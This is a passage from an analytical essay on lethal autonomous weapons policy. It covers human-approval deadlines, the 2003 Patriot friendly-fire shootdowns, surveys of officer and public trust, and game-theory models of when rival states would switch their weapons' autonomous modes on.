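The exemption's conditions are also in some tension. Supervision is useful only if the operator has time to step in, yet the exemption exists for attacks that leave almost no time to react. An operator watching a Phalanx engage a missile travelling at 900 metres per second probably can't prevent a mistaken first burst, but can switch off the gun before it turns to the next target. Supervision therefore works better over a series of engagements than within any single one.

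The exemption could change when the Pentagon updates the directive. In a June letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite would compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He listed the ability to terminate an attack and limits on geographic area among the directive's safeguards. Without those two, it would be hard to tell a local defence system from a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area.

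### Recent wars

The 2025 and 2026 wars involving Iran showed how little time people can have to approve engagements. In June 2025, Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, later told reporters that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base, and that the young officer directing them had roughly two minutes to succeed or fail. If one person had spent 10 seconds approving a shot at each missile in turn, the approvals would have taken 140 seconds, about 20 more than the officer had.

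Caine did not say which engagement mode the crews used. They may have let the system fire automatically, shared the work with it, or approved several missiles together. Iran had given notice of the attack, so the crews expected it and could settle many questions beforehand. The case is good evidence that such deadlines occur in war, but much weaker evidence that meeting them required firing without human approval.

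Just Security draws a different lesson from the 2026 war with Iran, where AI automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired. This can add to the pressure for autonomy even if humans must approve every strike, because software that finds targets faster gives them more decisions to make in the same amount of time.

### From defence to attack

The case for automatic defence rests on the fact that the enemy sets the defender's deadline. It doesn't obviously extend to attack, because an attacker can usually decide when to strike. Advocates usually connect the two by arguing that if one side's attacks run at machine speed, the other side's must too.

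Scharre repeated to 80,000 Hours a blunter version of Bob Work's worry about competitors who delegate more to machines, asking how the United States would respond if they "go to Terminators" and their decisions were bad but faster. Scharre sees strong competitive pressure to remove people from some kinds of fighting. He calls the danger an arms race in speed, which could also let machines escalate a conflict before people understood it. But he thinks it might take several decades for the pace of war in general to exceed what people can manage, and he expects human judgment to keep some value even then.

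American doctrine now contains a cautious form of the argument. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, described a revision of the procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. Officials had approved it in April without announcing it. In a chapter on the future, the document states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In the future it describes, AI would start actions and humans would monitor them. The claim covers targeting in general, not just shooting down incoming missiles, but the word "may" makes it tentative, and the same document warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

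A Pentagon official gave the usual assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy doesn't require this. The official also said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes on Aegis and Patriot, unless the official didn't count their older software as AI.

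Whether an attacker needs machine speed depends on how quickly its weapons reach their target. Approving a shot faster stops the other side from firing only if the time saved is longer than the flight time. Suppose two missile batteries detect each other at the same moment, and software approves battery A's shot after 5 seconds while a person approves battery B's after 30. If the missiles take 60 seconds to arrive, B still fires 35 seconds before A's missile lands. If they take 10 seconds, A destroys B 15 seconds before B would have fired.

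So the argument is much more convincing for drone swarms that meet at close range than for missile forces hundreds of kilometres apart. At long range, the faster side might still fire more often or move away sooner, but a delay of a few seconds for human approval is less likely to decide the battle.

Arms makers sometimes oversimplify the case for autonomy. BAE Systems' *What is autonomous engagement* argues that removing people makes sense because they can't decide within the seconds available for terminal homing. They rarely need to, because an operator can choose a ship a minute earlier and leave the rest to terminal guidance. The argument is stronger for weapons that share targets and coordinate a strike to overwhelm a defence. If half of them are lost on the way, the rest may have to divide up the targets again within seconds. Even then, a person could approve the full target list before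 launch and let the software decide only which weapon goes to which target.

A force can speed up its operations without giving up human control over attacks. The summary of a GovAI talk on deterrence, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, lists faster operations and reduced human control as separate characteristics of autonomous weapons. A force could automate target search, route planning and data sharing, which would remove many delays, and still wait for a person's approval before attacking, as the peacetime limit requires.

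### Attacks that can wait

A bridge, a fuel depot or an airfield will still be there in an hour, so a person has time to approve the strike. Many mobile targets also allow time for approval. If a missile launcher stops for ten minutes and a drone 15 km away flies at 50 metres per second, the drone needs five minutes to arrive. That leaves five minutes to spare, and a 30-second approval uses a tenth of them. Commanders who say there is no time for a human decision should have to show where between detection and strike those seconds matter.

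This objection fails when the target can shoot first, as in the close-range duel, or when the drone sees the launcher only as it starts to drive away. It also fails when there are too many targets to check in time. Suppose an air campaign has 1,000 targets, none of them urgent, and each takes five minutes to check properly. Checking them all takes 83 hours of work, or more than eight hours for ten people. A commander who wants to strike them all by morning has a reason to shorten the checks or hand them to software.

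### Approving a group or a period in advance

One person can approve many shots with one decision. If a radar shows 20 drones flying towards a base in formation, an officer could approve firing on all of them in 10 seconds, instead of taking 200 seconds to approve each target separately. The Department of Defense allows this for semi-autonomous weapons because it counts a particular flight of aircraft as a specific target group.

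Group approval works best when the group stays together and nothing else enters it, so an enemy has good reason to split up its drones, send them from several directions or mix them with decoys. The scattering tank formation poses the same problem on the ground, and Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible for what the swarm did next. The officer at the air base has an easier task, because drones heading for the base can be identified by their course, while a tank in a wood is hard to tell from other tanks.

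An officer might instead approve a period of time, letting a battery fire for the next ten minutes at anything that approaches fast and low from the north. This helps against saturation because it covers drones that nobody has seen yet. But the officer has approved a class of targets, so under the American definitions the battery is operating autonomously, and the officer has activated its latent autonomy for ten minutes. Time windows therefore limit autonomy, although some people propose them as a way to avoid it.

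Their proposal may still be sensible. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should judge AI by how far people keep control of the whole process, rather than by whether a human is in or on the loop. By that standard, an officer who has time to think and sets narrow conditions may have more control than one who presses "approve" every three seconds. The philosopher Nathan Wood goes further, arguing that armed forces can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time.

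The risk of engaging the wrong aircraft depends heavily on how long the window stays open. Suppose civilian or friendly aircraft that fit the conditions cross the area at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one crosses is about 6 percent during a two-minute window and about 86 percent during a one-hour window. The software or a supervisor might still recognise the aircraft, but a short window makes it much less likely that they will have to.

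An enemy can push a crew to let its weapons fire without human approval for longer periods by sending a few drones every half hour through the night. Renewing the permission each time is tiring, and a crew that ends it too early may be unprepared for the next drones. Permission first given as an exception for one raid could easily last until morning.

### More operators and earlier warning

The base facing 20 drones could hire three more operators. They would need consoles, training and a way to divide the sky among them, but a military that can afford modern interceptors can probably afford that too. SpaceNews reported that after the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

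Adding operators doesn't allow more time to respond to a single fast missile, though. If the missile leaves 12 seconds for a decision, four operators still have only 12 seconds. Adding staff is also a poor answer to cheap drones, because an attacker can add 100 drones far sooner than a defender can train the 17 extra people needed to approve the shots. Training was a weakness even without attacks on that scale. In 2010 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, concluded that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training.

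Earlier warning helps with both problems. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up can detect a sea-skimming missile from about 235 km away, which gives more than four minutes' warning even if the missile flies at 900 metres per second. One operator could approve every shot against the 20 drones by starting 140 seconds sooner, which requires detecting them 7 km farther out if they fly at 50 metres per second. A few cheap sensors placed beyond the base might do more than any rule to preserve human approval.

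But extra radar can't always provide more warning. An enemy can shoot down a radar aircraft or keep it too far away, and a submarine can launch missiles from inside the radar's extended range. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and released them close to Russian airfields. Commanders who fear a launch from a parked truck can't count on several minutes of warning. To get the full benefit of an automatic mode, they would have to leave it on for weeks while their own aircraft, and perhaps civilian ones, flew nearby.

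## Why commanders may leave autonomy off

Commanders at war also have reasons to keep approving attacks themselves, the most immediate being the danger to their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets within two weeks, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts 11 Patriot engagements in that campaign, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

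### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the battery destroyed the jet. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, Britain mainly blamed a fault in the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly. An Australian Army analysis, The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, described several failures that compounded one another and found no single cause.

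Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This was supposed to let people check each target a second time.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. That lifted the standby order, which had been an improvised limit on autonomy. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

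The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, responded by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot now needed specific permission, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre calls this loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns. But it did the coalition little harm, because no more ballistic missiles came. If Iraq had been firing dozens a day, commanders would probably have accepted more risk to their own aircraft.

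Pilots had lost trust in the Patriot even earlier. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some dropped chaff, manoeuvred to escape and called controllers to get the lock broken. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley found in 2017 that training was still not much longer, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connects a non-fatal incident in 2026 to the same danger, but the incident is weak evidence unless investigators show that automation contributed.

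### Wasted weapons and deception

A weapon that picks the wrong target may hit a friendly jet, or it may only waste a shot on a wreck or a decoy. How often it picks wrongly depends on what is in the area as well as on the software. Suppose a drone's software attacks 90 percent of the enemy vehicles it sees and mistakes 5 percent of other objects for enemy vehicles. In an area with 20 enemy vehicles and 100 other objects, it makes 18 correct attacks and 5 mistaken ones, so 22 percent of its attacks are wasted. If the enemy withdraws all but two of its vehicles, that share rises to 74 percent. Some of the mistaken attacks may also hit civilian trucks.

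An enemy can deliberately raise the error rate. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks and the attackers' sensors stopped recognising the tanks. The attackers needed a software update, and the article argues that such updates may have to come within hours. Scharre writes that enemies could also corrupt the data used to train the software, or plant false information where a weapon's sensors will find it.

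Decoys fool people as well as software, but human operators differ in experience and can warn one another. If 200 drones run the same software, they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. A commander who has only those 200 drones has a good reason to require a person to approve each attack.

### Escalation, blame and allies

Commanders in a limited war usually have orders not to hit certain targets, such as a neighbouring country's aircraft or the radars that warn of a nuclear attack. Political leaders may change those orders overnight. An operator who approves each attack can apply the change at once, but somebody has to recall or reprogram a weapon that is already searching for targets on its own.

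Scharre's examples of attacks that spread further than intended come from cyberspace. The Stuxnet worm, aimed at Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in 150 countries, though its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya worm had no such safeguards and spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, causing $10 billion in damage. A mistaken drone attack would spread less, because drones don't copy themselves and they run out of fuel, but it could still bring a new country into the war.

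An officer who allows an autonomous attack may have to answer for it. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Other officers could reasonably conclude that they would take the blame for the software's mistakes. But an officer who leaves an automatic mode off and then loses a barracks to a missile will also face an inquiry.

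Allies' objections to autonomy can have military consequences. A country that hosts a battery can insist on human approval, and one that contributes aircraft can refuse to fly them near weapons that might misidentify them. Such objections are strongest when the coalition is winning and can wait. A host country whose cities are under missile attack may want the automatic mode on. Even a fatal mistake need not break up a coalition. Britain stayed in the Iraq war after a US Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003, killing both crew members.

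### What officers and the public think

Many commanders also want to make the decision themselves, whatever the software's error rate. The best evidence is an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that US Army forces were using in a large war against a peer adversary, and said how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its autonomy, its purpose and the number of civilians it killed. Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, producing more than 800 ratings, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. They were a convenience sample and don't represent the whole US military.

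On a scale from 0 to 1, full autonomy reduced the officers' trust by 0.09 compared with a system in which people kept some control. That is about a third of a point on the five-point scale they used. Using a fully autonomous system for strikes reduced trust by 0.12. Other features mattered as much or more. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31, while the highest precision raised it by 0.11 and international regulation raised it by 0.09.

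These results suggest only moderate reluctance. Average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, slightly above neutral, compared with 0.68 for systems under shared control. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers could approve systems they didn't trust. Weaker evidence suggested that congressional approval increased trust. Lushenko thinks this may be because it shields commanders from blame. If so, political leaders could overcome some of the reluctance just by authorising the mode.

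Younger soldiers may be less cautious. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets, who trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

Public surveys find a similar mixture of opposition and flexibility. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that most Americans opposed such weapons and active-duty troops opposed them most. About one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a survey of the general public probably included very few troops.

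*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment that tested whether this opposition would last when people heard reasons for using the weapons. Horowitz told randomly chosen groups of Americans, for example, that the weapons would protect US troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, including when rivals were developing them. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him as saying that once adversaries have the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away".

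In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter argued that the design of Horowitz's experiment was biased towards the weapons. Horowitz replied that he had told some participants the weapons were no more effective than others, but he conceded that he never described them as worse. The experiment therefore shows that arguments for autonomy can increase support, but not how people would respond if they also heard the arguments against it. Horowitz also used a convenience sample.

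Lushenko, by contrast, found that officers' trust didn't depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the technology. The two results are compatible, because Lushenko asked whether officers trusted a system, and a rival's adopting it doesn't make it more reliable. One officer even worried that China might have developed countermeasures. An officer could distrust an autonomous mode and still want it because the enemy has it, so the survey is weak evidence that fear of a rival wouldn't lead commanders to switch autonomy on.

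More recent surveys suggest that mistakes matter a great deal to the public. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested several objections on Americans and found that the risk of attacking the wrong target reduced support most. In a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, Rosendorf and colleagues found that information about this risk had similar effects in each country. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that many Americans hold moral convictions about autonomous weapons, but that some views depend on results, especially the protection of civilians.

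*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI in January 2026. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country. The strongest predictor of support for military AI overall was a belief that AI benefits society. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed it to keep up. The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, so it is weak evidence of opinion in a country at war.

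### A mode that crews haven't practised

A mode that stays off in peacetime usually gets less testing, and crews practice with it less, so it is most dangerous when commanders first want to use it.

Testers need many trials to show that software rarely makes mistakes. If it makes none in 100 realistic trials, they can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3 percent. At that rate, 500 attacks on the first day of a war would include about 15 mistakes. After 3,000 trials without a mistake, testers could be equally confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, or one mistake in two such days. These figures assume that the trials resemble the war, but testers have to guess beforehand what the enemy will do and how confused their own side will be.

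Crews also need practice. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. Automation often increases the training crews need, because they must know how the software reaches its conclusions to recognise when it is wrong. In his view, a weapon is fully automatic in practice if the crew formally supervising it is poorly trained.

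Patriot's history is only a partial example of this problem. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in 1991 to shoot at Iraqi Scud missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for people to control directly. This is a clear example of an army activating latent autonomy in wartime. Hawley reports stories of near misses in that war, but no shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

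The Army came to trust the mode too much because it had worked. The Army then cut its crews' experience and training, and in 1992 it ignored Hawley's warnings. The deaths came 11 years later, in the next war. Early success with an unpractised mode can therefore persuade an army that it doesn't need more practice.

An army can reduce these risks by testing the mode and using it in exercises in peacetime, although Hawley warns that simulators prepare crews poorly for extreme situations. But that preparation also removes one of the best reasons to leave the mode off when war starts.

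### Lindsay's argument about institutions

More testing may not be enough if war itself is a bad environment for automation, as the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He starts from the view in economics that most current AI systems are tools for prediction. They fill in missing information, for example by estimating whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. A prediction is useful only if the system has good data and people have decided what they want to achieve. In business, institutions such as technical standards, contracts and company procedures help to provide both.

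In war, enemies hide and lie, battles differ from one another, and leaders disagree about their aims. Lindsay lists eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning and finds that war complicates all of them. The conditions include clear inputs and goals, many past examples, and that what the software has learned shouldn't change quickly. He concedes that one condition, a tolerance for error, seems easier to meet in war.

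Lindsay acknowledges that militaries already use automated weapons, and says they succeed because some military tasks are settled and well described, even in wartime. Shooting down a missile heading for a ship fits this description much better than deciding which vehicles to attack in a town. He expects AI to be most useful in areas such as logistics and administration, and he expects enemies to respond by corrupting data or moving the fight to places the software wasn't trained for.

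He also revives an objection by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that the programme's software would have to be "reliable when first used", though nobody could test it realistically and the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would have left no time for such repairs.

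AI has improved considerably since Lindsay wrote, especially at tasks that need background knowledge, so some of his conditions are now easier to meet. Better models help less with the shortage of wartime data and with enemies who change their behaviour. A more serious objection is that commanders compare automation with their alternatives. If jamming stops nine out of ten drones from reaching a target, software that often chooses badly may still look attractive.

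### Early and late in a war

A long war gives programmers the time that Parnas thought they would lack. Each battle produces recordings of real targets and mistakes, and leaders who are losing thousands of soldiers tolerate failures that would end a peacetime programme. The Lieber Institute article describes a cycle in which Russia and Ukraine quickly respond to each other's innovations.

The new data helps only if engineers can use it before the enemy changes again. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks. If engineers need three weeks to collect pictures, retrain the software and load it, the drones are always out of date. If they need three days, the drones are up to date for 11 days out of every 14.

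In the first days of a war, the reasons for restraint should usually outweigh the reasons to switch on autonomy in weapons that search for targets over a wide area. The software has little data on the enemy, friendly units are moving in unexpected ways, and trained operators are still available. Crews will probably still switch on defensive modes they have practised with. A government that expects to lose within a week may also accept a mode it knows is unreliable, since it doesn't expect to last long enough to benefit from later improvements.

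After months of fighting, the case for switching autonomy on should grow stronger if engineers can keep up with the enemy. Operators become scarce, and commanders learn where the software fails and can restrict it to the places where it works. The shift may still be slow, as the war in Ukraine suggests.

Experience from one war may also be less useful in another. Software trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields would face unfamiliar targets at sea or in a different country. An army that trusted it because of its record in Ukraine could repeat the mistake the US Army made with Patriot after 1991.

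## The incentive to switch before the adversary does

A commander who would rather keep approving attacks may still switch on autonomy because the enemy seems about to. The first-switch advantage is what a state gains by activating its latent autonomy before its adversary does. Suppose two drone fleets meet and only one can attack without waiting for its operators. That fleet may destroy much of the other before the other side's commanders switch on autonomy too. If they do so within minutes and have lost little by then, the advantage is small.

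A state can have several motives for activating or getting ready to, and they are easy to confuse.

- It preempts if it activates because it believes its rival is about to.
- It copies if it activates after the rival already has.
- It hedges if it writes the software, trains crews and buys drones so that it could activate quickly, but leaves the mode off.
- It may also activate because this pays whatever the rival does.

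The Patriot crews who used their automatic mode in 1991 belong to the last group. They wanted to stop Scud missiles, not to automate before Iraq did. Reassuring them that Iraq wouldn't automate would have changed nothing, whereas similar reassurance might well stop a state that was about to preempt. A state that only copies its rival can keep its limit on autonomy for as long as the rival does. So evidence that governments worry about rivals' autonomy doesn't by itself show that they would switch first.

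### What officials have said

In March 2016, Bob Work spoke of a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are." His remark describes copying a rival better than preempting one, because the competitor delegates first and the United States then decides how to respond. Work added that the Pentagon hadn't fully figured this out. Altmann and Sauer report that he also said that month that the race for speed would inexorably lead to delegating lethal authority, but the words they quote directly are more tentative.

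American officials made similar comments in 2026. General Caine said that US forces must assume from now on that they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" while the enemy jams and tracks them (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Commanders who plan on that assumption already expect the other side to use autonomy. But Caine was describing a threat to prepare for, and an army can prepare by hiding better or buying more interceptors.

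Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, came closer to linking American rules to an adversary's behaviour. Asked in May whether Directive 3000.09 was keeping pace with spending on autonomous weapons, he told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes his reasons, which included what an adversary could now do and what the Pentagon had learned in Iran. He also expected the policy to change more often than in the past. But his examples were a system that hunts for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Both would be useful even if China kept a human in charge of all its weapons.

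MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that in September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He was rejecting calls to slow AI development in general, so this is weak evidence about weapon autonomy. IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul* reported that at a House hearing in May, where Stanley also testified, Pentagon officials insisted that human decision-making remained central to the use of force.

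The Pentagon seems mostly to be hedging. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare a path to a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The next day the Army's acting secretary told the service to speed up fielding of autonomous weapons and vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Both steps would make it quicker to remove human approval later, though neither requires anyone to remove it.

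Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that it was only a matter of time before drones attacked people with no human involved, and he called for international rules. None of these officials said that their country would activate autonomy in a crisis because it expected a rival to do so within days. Officials with such a plan would have good reason to keep it quiet, since announcing it would give the rival a motive to move first, so their silence is only weak evidence against preemption. Still, the argument that states would preempt has to rest mainly on theory.

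### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), explains preemption with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this and shoot before he does. Schelling was concerned with nuclear war, in which each superpower might attack because it expected the other to attack out of the same fear.

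In Schelling's simplest model of two rational players, a small fear on each side doesn't grow as each side thinks about the other's fear. He had tried to show that it would, which seems the natural result. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attacks 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also had some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through irrationality or a mistake, and both sides knew these chances.

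When each side's chance of attacking was 20 percent, neither had a reason to attack deliberately, so the risk stayed at 20 percent each. When one side's chance was 80 percent, the other side wanted to strike first. The more dangerous side knew this, so both attacked. War was certain above 50 percent, but below that, worrying about the other side's worries added nothing to the danger.

Schelling did find a gradual spiral when fear changed how likely a side was to attack, rather than leading it to a firm decision. When two armed men face each other, a nervous one is more likely to shoot, which frightens the other and makes him more likely to shoot too. Governments can get into a similar spiral when they decide how much evidence they need from their warning systems before treating something as an attack. If they require less, they will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms,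 and their rival has to fear being attacked because of one.

Warning rules are probably the closest match to weapon autonomy. A government might tell its forces to switch on autonomy when three brigades report attacks by drones with no detectable operator link, then lower the number to one during a tense week. Suppose each side's chance of switching by mistake is 5 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 10 percent. If the fraction is nine-tenths, they settle at 50 percent. If each side's chance rises one point for every point the other's rises, both keep rising until somebody switches.

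### A game with two states

A simple game can show how much a state would have to fear its rival before it preempted. The game adapts Schelling's reasoning about attack to the decision to activate autonomy. Two states each decide once whether to switch on their latent autonomy, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

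| | Rival stays off | Rival switches on |
|---|---|---|
| State stays off | 4 | 0 |
| State switches on | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both leave autonomy off, because neither then risks shooting down its own aircraft, wasting weapons on decoys or starting a wider war by accident. A state that switches it on alone gains an edge over its rival but takes on those risks, so its payoff is 3. If both switch it on, both face the risks and neither has the edge. A state does worst if it keeps waiting for human approval while its enemy does not.

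Let *p* be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that the rival will switch. Its expected payoffs are:

staying off: 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*

switching on: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 3 − *p*

Switching is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/3. The same threshold comes from comparing two possible mistakes. Switching when the rival would have stayed off costs 4 − 3 = 1. Staying off when the rival switches costs 2 − 0 = 2. The threshold is the first cost divided by the sum of both:

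(4 − 3) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)) = 1/3

In a footnote, Schelling gives an equivalent rule in terms of odds. Under this rule, a state may switch even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back. If the rival has a 40 percent chance of switching, the state's expected payoff is 2.6 from switching and 2.4 from staying off.

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. If each state is confident that the other will leave autonomy off, both leave it off and get 4. If each expects the other to switch it on, both switch it on and get 2, which confirms what each expected. Even states that aren't aggressive will both switch if they doubt each other enough.

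### How the other pressures move the threshold

Jamming makes restraint less attractive even when both sides practise it. Suppose it cuts the payoff when both stay off from 4 to 3.2, because many remotely operated drones now miss. A state that switches needlessly then loses only 0.2, so the threshold falls to 0.2 / 2.2, or about 0.09. A state that would have tolerated a 30 percent chance that its rival would switch now tolerates only 9 percent, even though the rival is no more threatening than before.

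Faster attacks mainly hurt a state that leaves autonomy off while its adversary switches it on. If that state's payoff falls from 0 to −2 because people can no longer approve shots in time against an automated enemy, the threshold drops to 1/5. Danger to a state's own forces raises the threshold. If better evidence of friendly fire lowers both payoffs for switching by half a point, the threshold becomes 1/2.

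Jamming can also hurt the side that does it. Suppose each state has a 20 percent chance of switching for reasons of its own, and both know this. With a threshold of 33 percent, both leave autonomy off. State A then jams state B heavily, which lowers B's threshold to 9 percent. That is below the 20 percent chance that A switches, so B switches. A can predict this, so it switches too. By Schelling's logic, both sides switch if even one crosses its threshold.

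If the payoff for switching alone rises from 3 to 5, each state has reason to switch even if it doesn't fear that its rival will. Switching now yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival stays off, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival switches, so it is better whatever the state expects. Both states therefore switch and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get by staying off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances that the rival is peaceful only raise the expected payoff from switching. Repeated dealings between the states might change this, which would affect the credibility of their promises. The same dilemma arises even if the payoff for switching alone stays at 3, if jamming pushes the payoff for mutual restraint below that.

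Fear of a rival matters most under moderate pressure. If autonomy offers little and its risks are large, a state will switch only if it is nearly certain that its rival will. If human control has become almost useless, the state will switch even if it trusts its rival not to. So when both sides switch during heavy jamming, fear of each other may not be the cause.

Schelling also points out that a state can gain by limiting its own ability to strike by surprise, since this removes its motive to go first and lets its rival relax. He compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In the activation game, a state might require two officials to approve any change of mode and tell its rival about the rule. If the delay reduced the state's payoff for switching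 alone from 3 to 2, its threshold would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

### Small differences in what each side knows

In Schelling's model, each side knows exactly how dangerous the other is, which is a strong assumption for two governments in a crisis. The economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) relaxed this assumption in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* by allowing each side to have slightly different information. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a revised version in 2010.

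In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the peace ends as soon as either attacks. They separate a predatory incentive, which is what a group would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, from a preemptive one, which is what it would save by attacking at the same moment as an aggressive opponent instead of suffering a surprise attack. If both groups know the value of peace exactly, peace is possible whenever neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. If each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate, peace between equals lasts only when:

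value of lasting peace − value of striking first > value of simultaneous attack − value of suffering a surprise attack

With the activation game's numbers, the left side of this condition is 1 and the right side is 2, so mutual restraint fails. In general, restraint survives only if the threshold is above 1/2, because a state whose own estimate leaves it undecided has to assume roughly even odds that its rival will switch. It can't tell whether the rival's estimate is slightly better or slightly worse than its own. With a threshold of 1/3, such a state won't wait. The rival can reason the same way, so even states with somewhat better estimates begin to doubt each other.

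This result is more pessimistic than Schelling's, and it holds even when the estimates are very accurate. However, it depends on both sides following a long chain of reasoning about tiny differences, which real governments may not do. It also assumes that their private estimates are more precise than any public information. If a public signal showed both governments that restraint was still worthwhile, and each knew the other had seen it, restraint might survive at a lower threshold.

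Chassang and Padro i Miquel use the same model to explain how weapons can both deter attacks and encourage preemption. More destructive weapons weaken the predatory incentive by making war worse for the attacker, but they may also strengthen the preemptive incentive by hurting the victim of a surprise attack even more. Suppose better autonomous weapons reduce the payoff for switching alone from 3 to 2.5, for both switching from 2 to 1.5, and for staying off alone from 0 to −2. Attacking a restrained rival becomes less tempting, but the threshold still falls from 0.33 to 0.30 because being caught unprepared is now so much worse.

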